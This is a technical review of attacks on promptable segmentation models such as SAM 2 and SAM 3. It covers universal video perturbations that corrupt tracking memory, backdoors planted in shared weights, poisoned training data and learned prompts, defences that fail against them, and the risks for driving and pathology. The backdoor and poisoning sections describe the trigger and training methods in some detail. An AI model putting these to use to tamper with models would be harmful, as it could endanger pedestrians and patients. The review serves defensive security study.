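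Only frames with a clean score above 0.3 count, so a 100-frame video of a dog has 90 counted frames if the dog is behind a tree for the other 10. A frame collapses if the attack cuts its score by at least half, for example from 0.80 to 0.40 or less. If the first collapse occurs on the ninth of the 90 frames, latency is 9/90, or 10 percent. If 63 of the 90 frames collapse, coverage is 63/90, or 70 percent.

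A third measure, delayed coverage, is used for attacks that start partway through the video. Suppose the attack begins at frame 20 and the dog disappears behind the tree after that. Of frames 20 to 100, 71 count. If 57 of those collapse, delayed coverage is 80 percent.

| DAVIS17, SAM 3 | Latency (%) | Coverage (%) | Coverage from frame 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAP-SAM2, mask prompt | 52.5 | 35.9 | 43.6 |
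| AUV, mask prompt | 5.5 | 89.2 | 88.1 |
| UAP-SAM2, click prompt | 10.4 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| AUV, click prompt | 2.2 | 90.3 | 88.6 |

AUV is almost as effective when it starts late, so an attacker does not have to be present when the user selects the object. This agrees with the result for altering only later frames. DAVIS17 is not a driving benchmark, but at 30 frames a second, 89 collapsed frames last about three seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels roughly 40 metres.

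A video whose mask never collapses counts as 100 percent latency, so UAP-SAM2's average of 52.5 may combine many early failures with videos that never fail, and doesn't mean that masks typically fail halfway through. Coverage doesn't show whether the collapsed frames are consecutive. A mask that flickers on every other frame has the same coverage as one that disappears for half the video, but a filter could bridge the gaps much more easily in the first case.

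### Why the type of prompt hardly matters

Shen and colleagues trained AUV with mask prompts, yet it works almost as well when the prompt is a click, box or phrase. To explain this, they compared the features that SAM 3 produces when different prompts select the same object. The average cosine similarity between prompt types ranged from 0.61 to 0.86 in the decoder and from 0.98 to 1.00 in memory.

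This finding is to be expected because the memory encoder receives a mask and the frame's features, not the original click or box. If a click and a box produce the same mask, they should also produce nearly the same memory. Even if the masks differ a little, the identical frame features make the memories more similar. The finding still matters for security because switching from clicks to boxes does not give the user a separate memory unaffected by the attack.

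Training with other prompts confirms this. An AUV pattern trained with clicks lowered the DAVIS17 score with mask prompts to 17.7, and one trained with boxes lowered it to 15.2. Training UAP-SAM2 with boxes instead of clicks left that score at 62.1. Shen and colleagues also moved the click within the object, used up to 16 clicks, and shifted or resized the box, and AUV kept the score between 5.3 and 7.7 in every case.

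### Re-prompting, blurring and better memory

A user can respond to a lost object by selecting it again. Shen and colleagues simulated this by giving SAM 3 a perfect mask at regular intervals, from every second frame to every 25th. AUV remained effective at every interval and did more damage than UAP-SAM2. A correct mask replaces the wrong outline, but the frame still contains the attack pattern, so the new memory combines the right outline with damaged features. Someone would also have to supply these masks, and drawing one on every second frame would remove most of the benefit of using a tracker.

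AUV still worked when Shen and colleagues applied Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 1.0, which might remove the pattern's fine detail. This blur is fairly mild for high-resolution video, so the test gives little evidence about stronger filters, which would also blur the objects' edges. Skipping frames didn't help, because the remaining frames all contain the pattern and larger gaps between them make tracking harder. Removing some of the model's weights also didn't help.

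Changes to the memory bank were tested on the base-plus version of SAM 2.1. With mask prompts and no defence, the AUV attack lowers the model's score on DAVIS17 from 89.0 to 12.1.

| Change to the memory bank | J&F under AUV |
|---|---|
| Drop 25% of unprompted entries at random | 15.8 |
| Drop 50% | 16.4 |
| Drop 75% | 18.2 |
| SAM2Long, which searches among several possible memory histories | 15.9 |
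| DAM4SAM, which selects memories to avoid similar-looking objects | 15.8 |
| SAMURAI, which selects memories using the object's motion | 20.7 |

None of these changes comes close to restoring useful masks. Random dropping never removes the prompted frame, which AUV's first stage corrupts. The other methods choose between stored frames, but every frame contains the pattern. These methods might do better against an attack that lasts only a few frames, but Shen and colleagues did not test them against one.

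### Conflicting results for UAP-SAM2

UAP-SAM2 severely degraded SAM 3's performance in these video tests but had almost no effect in the August 2026 image study by Wang and colleagues. The two groups tested it under different conditions.

| | August image study | AUV study |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Phrases on images | Masks, clicks and boxes in video |
| Training data | 100 images | YouTube-VOS training videos |
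| Passes over the data | 1 | 10 |
| Perturbation budget | 8/255 | 10/255 |

The difference between images and video cannot explain the whole gap, because the two groups' results also differed on RefCOCO, a dataset of still images with descriptive phrases. In the August study, UAP-SAM2 lowered AP from 57.30 to 56.63. Shen and colleagues found that it lowered mIoU from 60.9 to 32.1. Both groups used the same model, dataset and type of prompt, so the remaining possible explanations are differences in training, budget and metric.

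Training is the most likely cause. UAP-SAM2's third objective compares neighbouring frames, but the August training set consisted of separate photographs. Unless Wang and colleagues found a substitute for those frames, the attack could not meaningfully optimise this objective.

### What the attacker needs

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that AUV does not support black-box optimisation. Their results on Cutie, XMem and SAM 2.1 show that the method works on different models, but not that a pattern made for one model works on another. Zhou and colleagues tested transfer between versions of SAM 2 and to SAM2Long. Transfer to SAM2Long is an easy case because SAM2Long changes how SAM 2 uses its memory without retraining it.

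The attacker must also be able to change the digital frames, because the pattern covers the whole image and has to line up with the pixels the model receives. Neither study filmed a printed pattern or tested video compression, which discards fine detail and could weaken the attack. Someone who can edit a stored video before a user opens it may need to alter only the frame the user will prompt, usually the first.

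The test videos mostly show people, animals and everyday objects, and the DAVIS17 validation set has only 30 videos. Driving video has small, distant objects and constant camera motion, so the scores could be higher or lower there. A single tissue slide has no earlier frames, so memory attacks would matter in pathology only if software processed tiles or neighbouring tissue sections as a sequence. The damage that AUV does to still images could matter even without a sequence.

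## Backdoors in shared weights and training data

A backdoor, unlike an attack on pixels or video memory, is already in the model when the victim installs it, so it matters how a team obtains its weights and training data.

### How a doctored model reaches its users

A team that uses Meta's weights unchanged only has to trust Meta. If it fine-tunes them on its own images, it must also trust whoever collected and labelled those images. If it downloads a version that someone else has fine-tuned, it must trust Meta, the uploader and everyone the uploader relied on. A checksum can confirm that the file is the one the uploader published, but not that the uploader trained it honestly.

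Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* that model providers often publish weights without the training videos, which may be private or commercially valuable. A missing dataset therefore doesn't look suspicious, and users can inspect only the weights.

Users can test the model, but ordinary test images rarely contain the trigger. If the trigger is an object that appears in one of every 1,000 images, a test set of 500 images has a 61 percent chance of not containing it. If it appears once and suppresses a mask that would have had an IoU of 0.85, the mean IoU over the 500 images falls by less than 0.002. Anyone who notices the missing mask will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

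Guan, Hu and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *BadSAM*, a month after SAM's release. Developers were customising SAM because it performed poorly on some specialised tasks, and Guan and colleagues showed that customised versions can hide malicious behaviour. They tested their attack on CAMO, a set of photographs of camouflaged objects.

### Why the usual method fails on SAM 2

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to add a trigger to some training images, replace their correct labels with wrong ones, and train the model as normal. This works well on image classifiers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried it on SAM 2 with four triggers: a solid patch, a faint square of random texture, a slight warp of the whole image, and a change to the image's coarse structure. They wanted SAM 2 to return an empty mask whenever a trigger was present.

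None of the four attacks worked. With a click as the prompt, SAM 2 returned an empty mask on at most 4.0 percent of the triggered DAVIS frames, compared with 2.1 percent for the clean model. The success rate was zero with box and mask prompts, and with every prompt on LVOS, a collection of longer videos.

Their explanation is that the prompt keeps the model on the true object. A classifier receives only an image, but SAM 2 also receives a location, and most of its training examples train it to segment whatever is there. To check this, they compared the gradients that clean and triggered frames produced in the image encoder. The average cosine similarity was between 0.26 and 0.29, so both kinds of frame pushed the encoder in broadly similar directions, and it never learned to treat triggered frames differently. Its attention maps also looked almost the same with and without the trigger.

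### BadVSFM

BadVSFM, an attack developed by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, splits the training into two stages. The first changes only the image encoder. It gives all triggered frames nearly the same features, whatever they show, by copying the features of an image the attacker chose. It also keeps the features of clean frames close to those of an untampered model. The second stage changes only the mask decoder, which learns to produce an empty mask for triggered frames regardless of the prompt and to imitate the original decoder on clean frames.

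With this method, the gradients from clean and triggered frames mostly point in opposing directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.21. The attention maps peak clearly at the trigger. The table gives the percentage of triggered DAVIS frames on which SAM 2 returned an empty mask. The results on LVOS were within 4 percentage points of these.

| Trigger | Click | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
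| Faint texture | 95.3 | 94.1 | 66.1 |
| Solid patch | 93.0 | 92.2 | 48.3 |
| Slight warp | 85.5 | 87.0 | 43.6 |
| Change to coarse structure | 64.9 | 52.2 | 26.3 |

The attack is generally less successful when the prompt contains more information about the object. A click gives one position, a box gives the object's extent, and a mask gives its complete outline on the first frame. SAM 2 keeps that frame in its memory bank, so the correct outline probably continues to help on later frames. The difference between clicks and boxes is small, and it reverses for the warp trigger. Only a mask offers much protection, and not on every model. On BioSAM2, a biomedical version of SAM 2, the attack still succeeded on 88.6 percent of frames with mask prompts.

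These percentages may understate the damage because a mask with a single stray pixel counts as a failed attack. Zhang, Sun and colleagues do not report how accurate the remaining masks were.

Most of the backdoor seems to be in the encoder. The first stage alone produced empty masks on about 94 percent of frames with either click or box prompts, whereas the second stage alone did so on 3.9 percent with clicks and none with boxes. The second stage mainly repairs the damage that the first does to clean frames. This is a concern for companies that keep a downloaded encoder and train a new decoder. If the encoder's output no longer represents the object in triggered frames, a new decoder may also fail to segment it, although nobody tested this.

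Forcing the model to output a mask of a chosen shape was harder than erasing the mask. When the attack aimed for a circle in the centre of the frame, the average overlap with that circle was 42 percent for click prompts, 38 percent for box prompts and 15 percent for mask prompts.

### Traffic cones, leaves and baseballs

A coloured patch in the corner of every frame is easy to spot, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues also used everyday objects as triggers. With click prompts, the attack succeeded on 93.7 percent of frames with a leaf, 91.3 percent with a traffic cone and 92.2 percent with a baseball.

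Software generated the objects in this experiment in the lower left of each frame; no one filmed real ones. The model may therefore have learned to recognise cones in general, or only some peculiarity of the generated ones. If the backdoor also responded to real cones, an attacker would only have to put one beside the road. However, a backdoor that responded to every cone would be fairly easy to discover, because any test drive past roadworks would set it off, so an attacker would probably prefer a rarer object.

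Another test, also digital, altered the patch trigger or the whole frame to imitate filming conditions. The table shows some of the success rates in percent.

| Change | Click | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 93.1 | 42.7 |
| Trigger rotated by 45° | 82.5 | 77.5 | 41.6 |
| Trigger at half size | 76.4 | 75.9 | 36.3 |
| Local motion blur | 73.8 | 63.0 | 27.0 |
| Three quarters of the trigger covered | 68.1 | 66.0 | 35.7 |
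| Strong JPEG compression | 98.0 | 96.8 | 76.1 |

The size result matters most for driving, because an object looks half as wide from 40 metres as it does from 20. The backdoor was somewhat less reliable with a half-size trigger, and the test did not include smaller ones. The apparent improvement under JPEG compression may have little to do with the backdoor. Heavy compression also degrades the image of the object, so a clean model might also fail to segment it, but the test did not include one.

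Every frame in the main tests contained the trigger. A roadside trigger would be in view for only part of a video, and the system would often have started tracking a pedestrian or car before the trigger appeared, so the memory bank would already contain correct masks. The published results do not show how many triggered frames it would then take to erase an object, or whether the mask would return once the trigger was out of sight.

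Zhang, Sun and colleagues cite autonomous driving and digital pathology as motivation but tested neither. They attacked two medical models, BioSAM2 and MedSAM2, but evaluated them on the general videos in DAVIS and LVOS. The results show that someone can plant a backdoor in these models, but not whether it would still work after a hospital fine-tuned the model on its own scans or whether it would respond to a trigger on a tissue slide.

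### How well the backdoor hides

Zhang, Sun and colleagues say that BadVSFM largely preserves clean performance, but they mostly compare it with other backdoored models. Its J&F scores on clean DAVIS videos compare less favourably with those of the clean model.

| Model | Click | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.6 | 72.9 | 74.0 |
| Usual backdoor training, patch | 36.8 | 57.9 | 63.8 |
| BadVSFM, patch | 37.7 | 58.6 | 64.3 |

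BadVSFM lost between 10 and 15 points. The losses in mIoU were smaller, at 9 points for clicks, 5 for boxes and 1 for masks. On LVOS, J&F fell by 4 points for clicks and 8 for boxes, and hardly fell for masks.

The J&F scores need some caution because the formula printed in the paper would make J&F at least as high as mIoU, yet every J&F score in the main results is lower. The scores may come from the standard contour measure instead. If so, contour accuracy with click prompts fell from about 41 to 20, so the backdoored model drew much worse outlines even without the trigger.

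A team that ran Meta's original model on the same videos would notice a difference of this size but might not suspect a backdoor, since a model fine-tuned for ultrasound can be expected to lose some accuracy on everyday videos. An attacker may also be able to reduce the loss by training further on clean data. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried this as a defence, mIoU with clicks rose from 55.6 to 78.4, well above the clean model's 64.2, and the backdoor still worked on 97.8 percent of frames.

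### Five defences that did not work

The study tested fine-tuning and four other defences. Pruning removes channels from the model's last convolutional layer, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. PGBD uses typical features of clean examples to correct the model's internal activations. Spectral Signatures searches for training examples with statistically unusual features. STRIP disturbs an input and flags it if the output remains suspiciously stable. The table gives attack success in percent, with fine-tuning and pruning at the strongest settings that Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried.

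| Defence | Click | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 92.2 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 97.8 | 98.4 | 44.1 |
| Pruning | 98.2 | 96.6 | 42.4 |
| PGBD | 91.5 | 91.9 | 45.3 |
| Spectral Signatures | 97.9 | 88.8 | 53.2 |
| STRIP | 97.9 | 92.2 | 53.0 |

Pruning with mask prompts gave the largest improvement, 6 points. This is probably within normal variation, because the undefended model in the filming-conditions test scored 42.7 with mask prompts instead of 48.3. According to the paper's text, fine-tuning increased the success rate for all three prompts, but with masks the rate fell by 4 points.

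The fine-tuning test was also small, using at most 10 percent of the original data, and DAVIS contains only 150 videos. A company that fine-tunes on thousands of its own videos might weaken the backdoor more. The study does not report the most useful figures for Spectral Signatures and STRIP, which are how many triggered inputs they catch and how many clean ones they flag by mistake.

A team can avoid having to repair a suspect checkpoint by starting again from Meta's original weights. It then loses whatever the third party's fine-tuning had added, and it still has to trust its own training data.

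### Doctored training images

BadVSFM assumes the attacker controls the whole training process. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, consider an attacker who can only add doctored images and labels to a dataset that someone else uses for training. Their attack, BadSeg, first chooses a trigger by testing candidates on a substitute model. It then selects pairs of classes that the substitute already treats as similar, such as cars and road, because these are easier to confuse.

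Most of the experiments used ordinary segmentation models with a fixed list of classes, trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. The attacks made the models label cars as people or road, road as cars, or pavement as road. They changed the labels of 91 to 98 percent of the targeted pixels, and still changed 85 to 93 percent when only 5 percent of the training images carried the trigger. An attacker could also restrict the effect to one marked car, or to marked cars that were red, which would make the backdoor even harder to find by accident.

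The attack's success varied by class. When the goal was to have an object labelled as road, the attack relabelled 94 percent of car pixels, 75 percent of person pixels and 1 percent of train pixels. Zhang, Tian and colleagues attribute the result for trains to their rarity in the dataset. A trigger in the centre of a car relabelled 94 percent of its pixels, compared with 70 percent for a trigger elsewhere in the image. The researchers describe how someone could print the trigger and stick it on a parked car, but they did not test this.

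Fine-tuning helped more against this attack than against BadVSFM. Using 10 percent of the clean data, it reduced the attack's success rate to between 49 and 58 percent. BDD100K has 10,000 images labelled for segmentation, so even that share contains far more varied scenes than a few DAVIS videos. Pruning had almost no effect. Training that tries to isolate poisoned images left the success rate at 78 percent or more, and three methods for detecting triggered images mostly did little better than guessing.

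The paper also reports an attack on the tiny version of Segment Anything Model 2 (SAM 2), tested on photographs of chemistry laboratories. The attack distorted masks, erased them or added false ones, with success rates of 91 to 92 percent. Zhang, Tian and colleagues say that the model remained accurate on clean images but give no accuracy score for this experiment. Their driving results come from models with fixed classes, so the paper does not show whether the attack works on SAM 2 in driving scenes.

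The SAM 2 result seems to contradict Zhang, Sun and colleagues, who found that ordinary training on doctored data hardly works on this model. Several differences could explain this. BadSeg optimises its trigger, and the laboratory test used still images instead of video. The main driving results came from training data with four times BadVSFM's share of doctored images, but the paper does not give the share for SAM 2. It also defines success only for models with class labels, so the 91 percent success rate for erased masks may include masks that are not completely empty.

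Four standard triggers failed on two video datasets, but that is not strong enough evidence that prompts protect a fine-tuned SAM 2 from doctored images. Teams that fine-tune the model shouldn't assume this protection until someone runs both methods on the same data.

### Backdoored prompts in pathology

Developers can also adapt a model by training only a prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged. The prompt is a short list of learned vectors, unlike the clicks and boxes that a person gives SAM. Such prompts are used in medical classifiers modelled on CLIP, which compare an image with a text description of each possible class. Instead of writing "a histopathology image of a tumour", a developer trains vectors that go in front of the class name and improve the match.

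*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in learned prompt vectors. A dishonest service could train a backdoored prompt for a hospital, or an attacker could upload one to a public repository. The model's published weights stay unchanged, so a software inventory that lists only model weights would miss the tampered prompt.

The attack trains the vectors together with a faint noise pattern, so that images containing the pattern receive the diagnosis the attacker chose. Khan and colleagues call the noise imperceptible, but the trigger also includes a small patch in the corner of the image. Someone has to add both to the digital file when the model is used, which requires the same access as other attacks that alter pixels.

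The pathology experiments tested two models, PLIP and QuiltNet, on images of colorectal tissue (Kather), cell nuclei from many cancers (PanNuke) and the digestive system (DigestPath). The attack usually changed accuracy on clean images by only a few points. A backdoored prompt trained for one model often worked on another, but not equally well in both directions. Among the chest X-ray models, backdoors made for MedCLIP stayed almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, while those made for BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP.

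Their defence, DePLe, trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images and pushes it away from the suspect prompt. The table shows the percentage of images containing the trigger that received the attacker's diagnosis.

| Model and dataset | No defence | JPEG compression | DePLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP, Kather | 98.2 | 55.5 | 21.2 |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 96.4 | 74.2 | 46.6 |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 96.8 | 87.4 | 36.9 |
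| QuiltNet, Kather | 95.5 | 45.3 | 66.6 |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 90.5 | 68.7 | 51.6 |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 82.0 | 60.2 | 66.4 |

DePLe also raised clean accuracy in all six cases, while compression lowered it in five. But with DePLe, between a fifth and two thirds of the triggered images still received the wrong diagnosis. The new prompt was trained without the trigger, so much of the remaining effect probably comes from the noise acting as an ordinary adversarial perturbation on the unchanged image encoder. Khan and colleagues do not report how often the attack succeeds if the hospital simply discards the suspect prompt and trains another, so it is unclear how much protection comes from pushing the new prompt away from the old one.

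## Road scenes: how the models are used and what has been measured

Published work on driving mostly uses promptable models offline, to label training images and prepare simulations. Researchers have also proposed running them in the vehicle, but the large versions are slow. A missing mask in a moving car matters within about a second, while a wrong mask in a training set can affect every car that later runs a network trained on it.

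### Labelling training images

Drawing outlines by hand is expensive, so some driving datasets have only boxes around objects. In a university pilot study, *SAM-Enhanced Segmentation on Road Datasets*, Tahves, Bellone and colleagues (2026) used SAM to turn the boxes in one such dataset, the Zenseact Open Dataset, into masks of vehicles, people and signs. They ran SAM on more than 100,000 frames and inspected 6,400 of the results, of which they kept 2,300 (36 percent).

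Some errors come from the software's rules for handling SAM's inputs and outputs. The software discards boxes smaller than 15 pixels for people and signs, and 30 pixels for vehicles, because SAM is unlikely to outline such small objects well. Every pixel is background by default, so a distant pedestrian whose box is too small stays labelled as background. Where two masks overlap, people take priority over signs and vehicles, so if a pedestrian's mask spills onto a parked car, the software labels those car pixels as a person.

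Systematic errors like these are worse than random ones because a network can learn them. If SAM cuts off the lowest fifth of every pedestrian, a network trained on its masks will tend to do the same. If the test masks also come from SAM, that network can score a perfect IoU of 1 while missing a fifth of every person, whereas a network that outlines the whole person would score only 0.80.

Tahves and colleagues took their training and test frames from the same set of 2,300, so any systematic error that the inspection missed is probably in both. In dry daylight, their best single network had an IoU of 70.0 percent for vehicles and 39.1 percent for people. These scores measure agreement with SAM's accepted masks, which may differ from what a careful human would draw.

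The team also used the masks to label points from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers often combine cameras with lidar, hoping that the two won't fail at the same time. If SAM misses the same kind of object throughout a dataset, networks for both sensors can learn to miss it.

A more cautious method lets SAM adjust only the edges of hand-drawn masks. Tahves and colleagues used it on data from Iseauto, an experimental self-driving vehicle, and limited how many pixels SAM could change. In rain and at night, this raised the IoU for people by an average of 3.2 points and lowered it for vehicles by 0.4. Part of the gain could be circular if SAM also adjusted the test masks. But the pixel limit helps security, because SAM can't erase a whole pedestrian even if it fails completely.

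Labelling has some advantages over live driving as a target. The images are stored, so the attacker has no deadline, and the Zenseact labels came from the largest public version of SAM, which an attacker could also obtain. The altered labels would still have to pass any later inspection, where a missing distant sign would probably attract less attention than a missing lorry. The image attacks on SAM described earlier were not tested on a labelling process like this one.

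Commercial labelling services such as Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth and Scale AI label data with AI assistance and check the results, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The AI they use is not necessarily a promptable model. *SAM2Auto* (2025), which proposes automatic annotation, warns that models pretrained on general data can introduce biases and inaccuracies into driving labels.

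### Simulations, maps and smaller networks

*Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model for simulation that generates realistic video from inputs such as depth maps or object masks. To make the masks for training, NVIDIA ran GroundingDINO, a detector prompted with text phrases, on the first frame of each video, and SAM 2 then tracked the detected objects. Objects that enter the video later, such as a cyclist riding into view, would probably get no mask.

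NVIDIA uses the same two models to check the output. It segments the original and generated videos, matches the masks and averages their IoU. The test set includes 200 driving clips. To remove false matches, the calculation drops pairs with an IoU below 0.1, which can also hide the loss of an object from the generated video. If a car, a bus, a tree and a sign each score 0.80 and a cyclist is missing, the average is still 0.80, whereas counting the cyclist as zero would give 0.64. A developer could then train or test a driving system on a video that lacks the hazard it was supposed to contain.

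This problem doesn't affect every simulation. NVIDIA's driving version takes detailed road maps and lidar as inputs instead of SAM 2 masks. In the Cosmos workflow for the driving simulator CARLA, the simulator produces the segmentation itself from the known positions of its objects. The successor model, NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Transfer2.5*, accepts segmentation from either a simulator or real video.

There is less evidence that promptable models are used for map-making. NVIDIA built the road maps for its driving version from a lidar map of the city, using an in-house labelling system followed by human checks. NVIDIA's description of that system does not mention SAM or another promptable model. If a promptable model did label such a map and missed a stop line, every car using the map would have the same error until someone corrected it.

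Promptable models can also be used to train smaller networks, for example on SAM's masks. The best single network from the Zenseact study processed 27.8 frames per second on a consumer graphics card. The team also merged several specialised networks into a more accurate but slower one, which they suggest using to label more data or train faster networks. Doing so would pass on SAM's errors a second time, and the developers of the final network might not know that SAM was involved.

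### Running in the vehicle

*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, lists SAM among the models that autonomous systems can use for perception. This does not show that any production car runs it. The more detailed evidence comes from research prototypes. *AD-SAM*, by Patel, Camarena and colleagues (2025), combines SAM's largest image encoder with a smaller conventional one. The model needs no prompt and assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. It reached an mIoU of 76.3 percent on Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes, and 64.7 percent on the more varied BDD100K.

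Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design AD-SAM for real-time use. The table combines their timings with those in *Segment-Anything Models Achieve Zero-shot Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The last column shows how far a car at 50 km/h travels while the model processes one image.

| Model | Graphics card | Time per image (ms) | Distance at 50 km/h (m) |
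|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, a conventional network | RTX A6000 | 43 | 0.6 |
| SAM, largest, adapted to driving classes | RTX A6000 | 172 | 2.4 |
| AD-SAM | RTX A6000 | 200 | 2.8 |
| SAM | RTX 3090 | 452 | 6.3 |
| MobileSAM | RTX 3090 | 8 | 0.1 |

Only some of the models are therefore too slow. MobileSAM has 5.8 million parameters, compared with 632 million for SAM, and runs faster than DeepLabV3, although the two were timed on different graphics cards. All the timings come from desktop or workstation cards, and a car's computer must also run other tasks.

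AD-SAM leaves SAM's public encoder unchanged, which helps an attacker. Its second encoder might limit the damage from an attack on the first, or the errors might still reach the final labels. Patel and colleagues measured AD-SAM's accuracy but did not test attacks on it.

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres per second. If a pedestrian's mask disappears for one second and nothing else detects the person, the car travels that distance without reacting. If it then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs another 14 metres to stop, so the missing second doubles the total distance to 28 metres. If the pedestrian is 25 metres away when the mask disappears, a car that brakes immediately stops with 11 metres to spare, while a car that brakes a second later hits the person at about 22 km/h. These figures leave out all other delays.

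How much a missing mask matters depends on the rest of the vehicle. A radar, a lidar or a separate camera detector may still pick up the pedestrian during that second, and the car can then brake normally. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out that Tesla's driver-assistance systems deliberately omit lidar and radar. A camera-only system can still have several detectors, but they protect less if they share an image encoder. Memory attacks have caused longer failures in general videos, and a similar failure on the road would leave the car without the mask for longer.

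### Rain, snow and drops on the windscreen

Bad weather can make masks less accurate even without an attacker. In *Robustness of Segment Anything Model (SAM) for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Shan and Zhang (2023) added five kinds of artificial weather or lighting, each at five levels of severity, to 100 BDD100K images. They had SAM segment everything in each image, then compared each labelled object with the SAM mask that fit it best. The mIoU on the original images was 71.6 percent.

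| Condition | Level 1 (mIoU, %) | Level 3 (mIoU, %) | Level 5 (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 69.4 | 49.1 | 44.0 |
| Snow | 63.6 | 55.0 | 49.7 |
| Frost | 66.1 | 56.6 | 53.9 |
| Fog | 66.9 | 65.1 | 61.7 |
| Strong light | 69.8 | 67.4 | 63.9 |

Heavy rain lowered the score the most, by 27.7 points. The paper's text gives 21.9 points as the largest drop at the highest level, but that is the figure for snow. The score for rain fell sharply from 67.2 at level 2 to 49.1 at level 3. This may reflect how the researchers drew the rain in Photoshop more than a threshold in real weather.

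Picking the best-fitting mask requires the correct answer, which a car doesn't have, so a live system would have to choose among the masks in some other way and would sometimes choose badly. But a good box around each object might have produced better masks than SAM's untargeted mode. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how a system with a detector would perform in the same weather.

*Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* used clicks instead. The researchers ran SAM on Cityscapes images and kept the largest masks. They then clicked on the centre of each mask in versions of the same image that neural networks had altered to show snow, wet roads, night or drops on the windscreen. The table shows the average IoU between the new masks and SAM's original ones. The values come from the paper's histograms because those for night and wet roads are swapped in its text.

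| Scene | Without drops (IoU, %) | With drops (IoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 76 |
| Snow | 87 | 54 |
| Wet road | 80 | 57 |
| Night | 70 | 39 |

Drops made segmentation much worse in every condition, which the researchers link to SAM's reliance on texture. In this dataset, snow, night and wet roads mainly change the image's colours, while drops change its texture. This also helps explain why snow seems to have little effect here but seriously degraded segmentation in Shan and Zhang's test, where it obstructed the view.

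Because clicks are ambiguous, a low IoU in this test can occur even when the mask is good. For example, SAM might outline a whole car in the original image and only its door in the altered one. SAM's original masks could also be wrong. The test kept only the largest masks, so it provides little evidence about distant pedestrians.

### Why two studies reach different conclusions

The red-teaming researchers conclude that SAM isn't ready for critical uses such as autonomous driving without further work. Yan and colleagues, who also published in 2024 and used Cityscapes, describe its robustness as acceptable. The two groups tested different systems and scored them differently.

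Yan and colleagues combined SAM with a second network, either SegFormer or OneFormer, that predicts a class for each pixel. SAM supplies the outlines, and each mask takes the most common class among its pixels. If SAM splits a bus into two halves, both are still labeled "bus", and the score doesn't change. In the click test, a mask of half the bus would have an IoU of 0.5 with the original. Much of the damage that lowers the red-teaming scores would therefore not change the score Yan and colleagues used.

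They attacked the combination on 500 images with projected gradient descent, the step-by-step white-box method, using ten steps per image. The snow column shows a separate test with the heaviest artificial snow and no attack.

| Combination | Clean (mIoU, %) | Attack, 8/255 (mIoU, %) | Attack, 16/255 (mIoU, %) | Heaviest snow (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM and OneFormer | 80.0 | 53.5 | 52.1 | 36.0 |
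| SAM and SegFormer | 73.0 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 23.6 |
| MobileSAM and OneFormer | 75.3 | 49.6 | 52.1 | 21.0 |
| MobileSAM and SegFormer | 68.9 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 16.0 |

Yan and colleagues attribute the robustness to SAM's size and its huge training set, but their own results don't support this very well. Under attack at 8/255, replacing SAM with the much smaller MobileSAM lowered the score by only about 4 points, while replacing OneFormer with SegFormer lowered it by about 30. With SegFormer, the score fell below the 28.8 and 29.5 percent that two older networks scored in an earlier study.

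OneFormer probably provides most of the resistance. The study has no score for OneFormer alone under attack, so it can't show how much SAM adds. In tests with ordinary image damage, such as snow, fog and blur, one version of OneFormer did better without SAM for all 19 types.

The attack may also have been weak. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 should let an attacker do much more harm, but the scores barely moved, and both MobileSAM combinations scored slightly higher. The attack may have struggled to find better perturbations because choosing the most common class has no useful gradient. Attacks on SAM's image features had already destroyed most masks on general photographs at 8/255.

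The two studies disagree less than they first appear to, because the red-teaming study tested only weather and drops on its street scenes and used photographs of people for its adversarial attacks. In snow, it reported less damage than Yan and colleagues did. Their case for robustness rests largely on comparing SAM with other networks, many of which did even worse, whereas the red-teaming study measures whether SAM still produces the same mask. A model that outperforms others in heavy snow may still be too unreliable for driving.

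### Tampered camera feeds and objects on the road

The perturbations that Yan and colleagues tested change the image after the camera captures it, so an attacker needs access to the camera's software or its connection to the car's computer. With that access, the attacker could add the same universal perturbation to every frame.

Without such access, an attacker must put something in front of the camera, such as a printed patch. In an example from *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a patch in a Cityscapes image caused PIDNet, a fast conventional network, to mislabel pixels that the patch did not cover. A patch on a wall could therefore affect how a network labels the road beside it.

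*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) found few physical attacks on segmentation. One was a billboard that Nesti and colleagues had optimised for a particular scene.

In *Adversarial Manhole*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) designed a patch that looks like a manhole cover. They used it to attack DDRNet, another conventional segmentation network, and a network that estimates distance from a single camera. They trained the patch on images from CARLA, varying its position, brightness and orientation so it would work in more than one view. They also penalised abrupt colour changes, which are hard to print, and differences from pictures of real manhole covers.

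Before the attack, DDRNet correctly labelled the road where the patch would go. With the patch in place, it labelled 96 percent of those pixels as something other than road, usually an obstacle such as a wall, person or vehicle. Ordinary manhole covers and random patterns had no effect. The mislabelled area was about the size of the patch. The patch also changed the distance estimates by an average of 43 percent, over an area more than twice its size.

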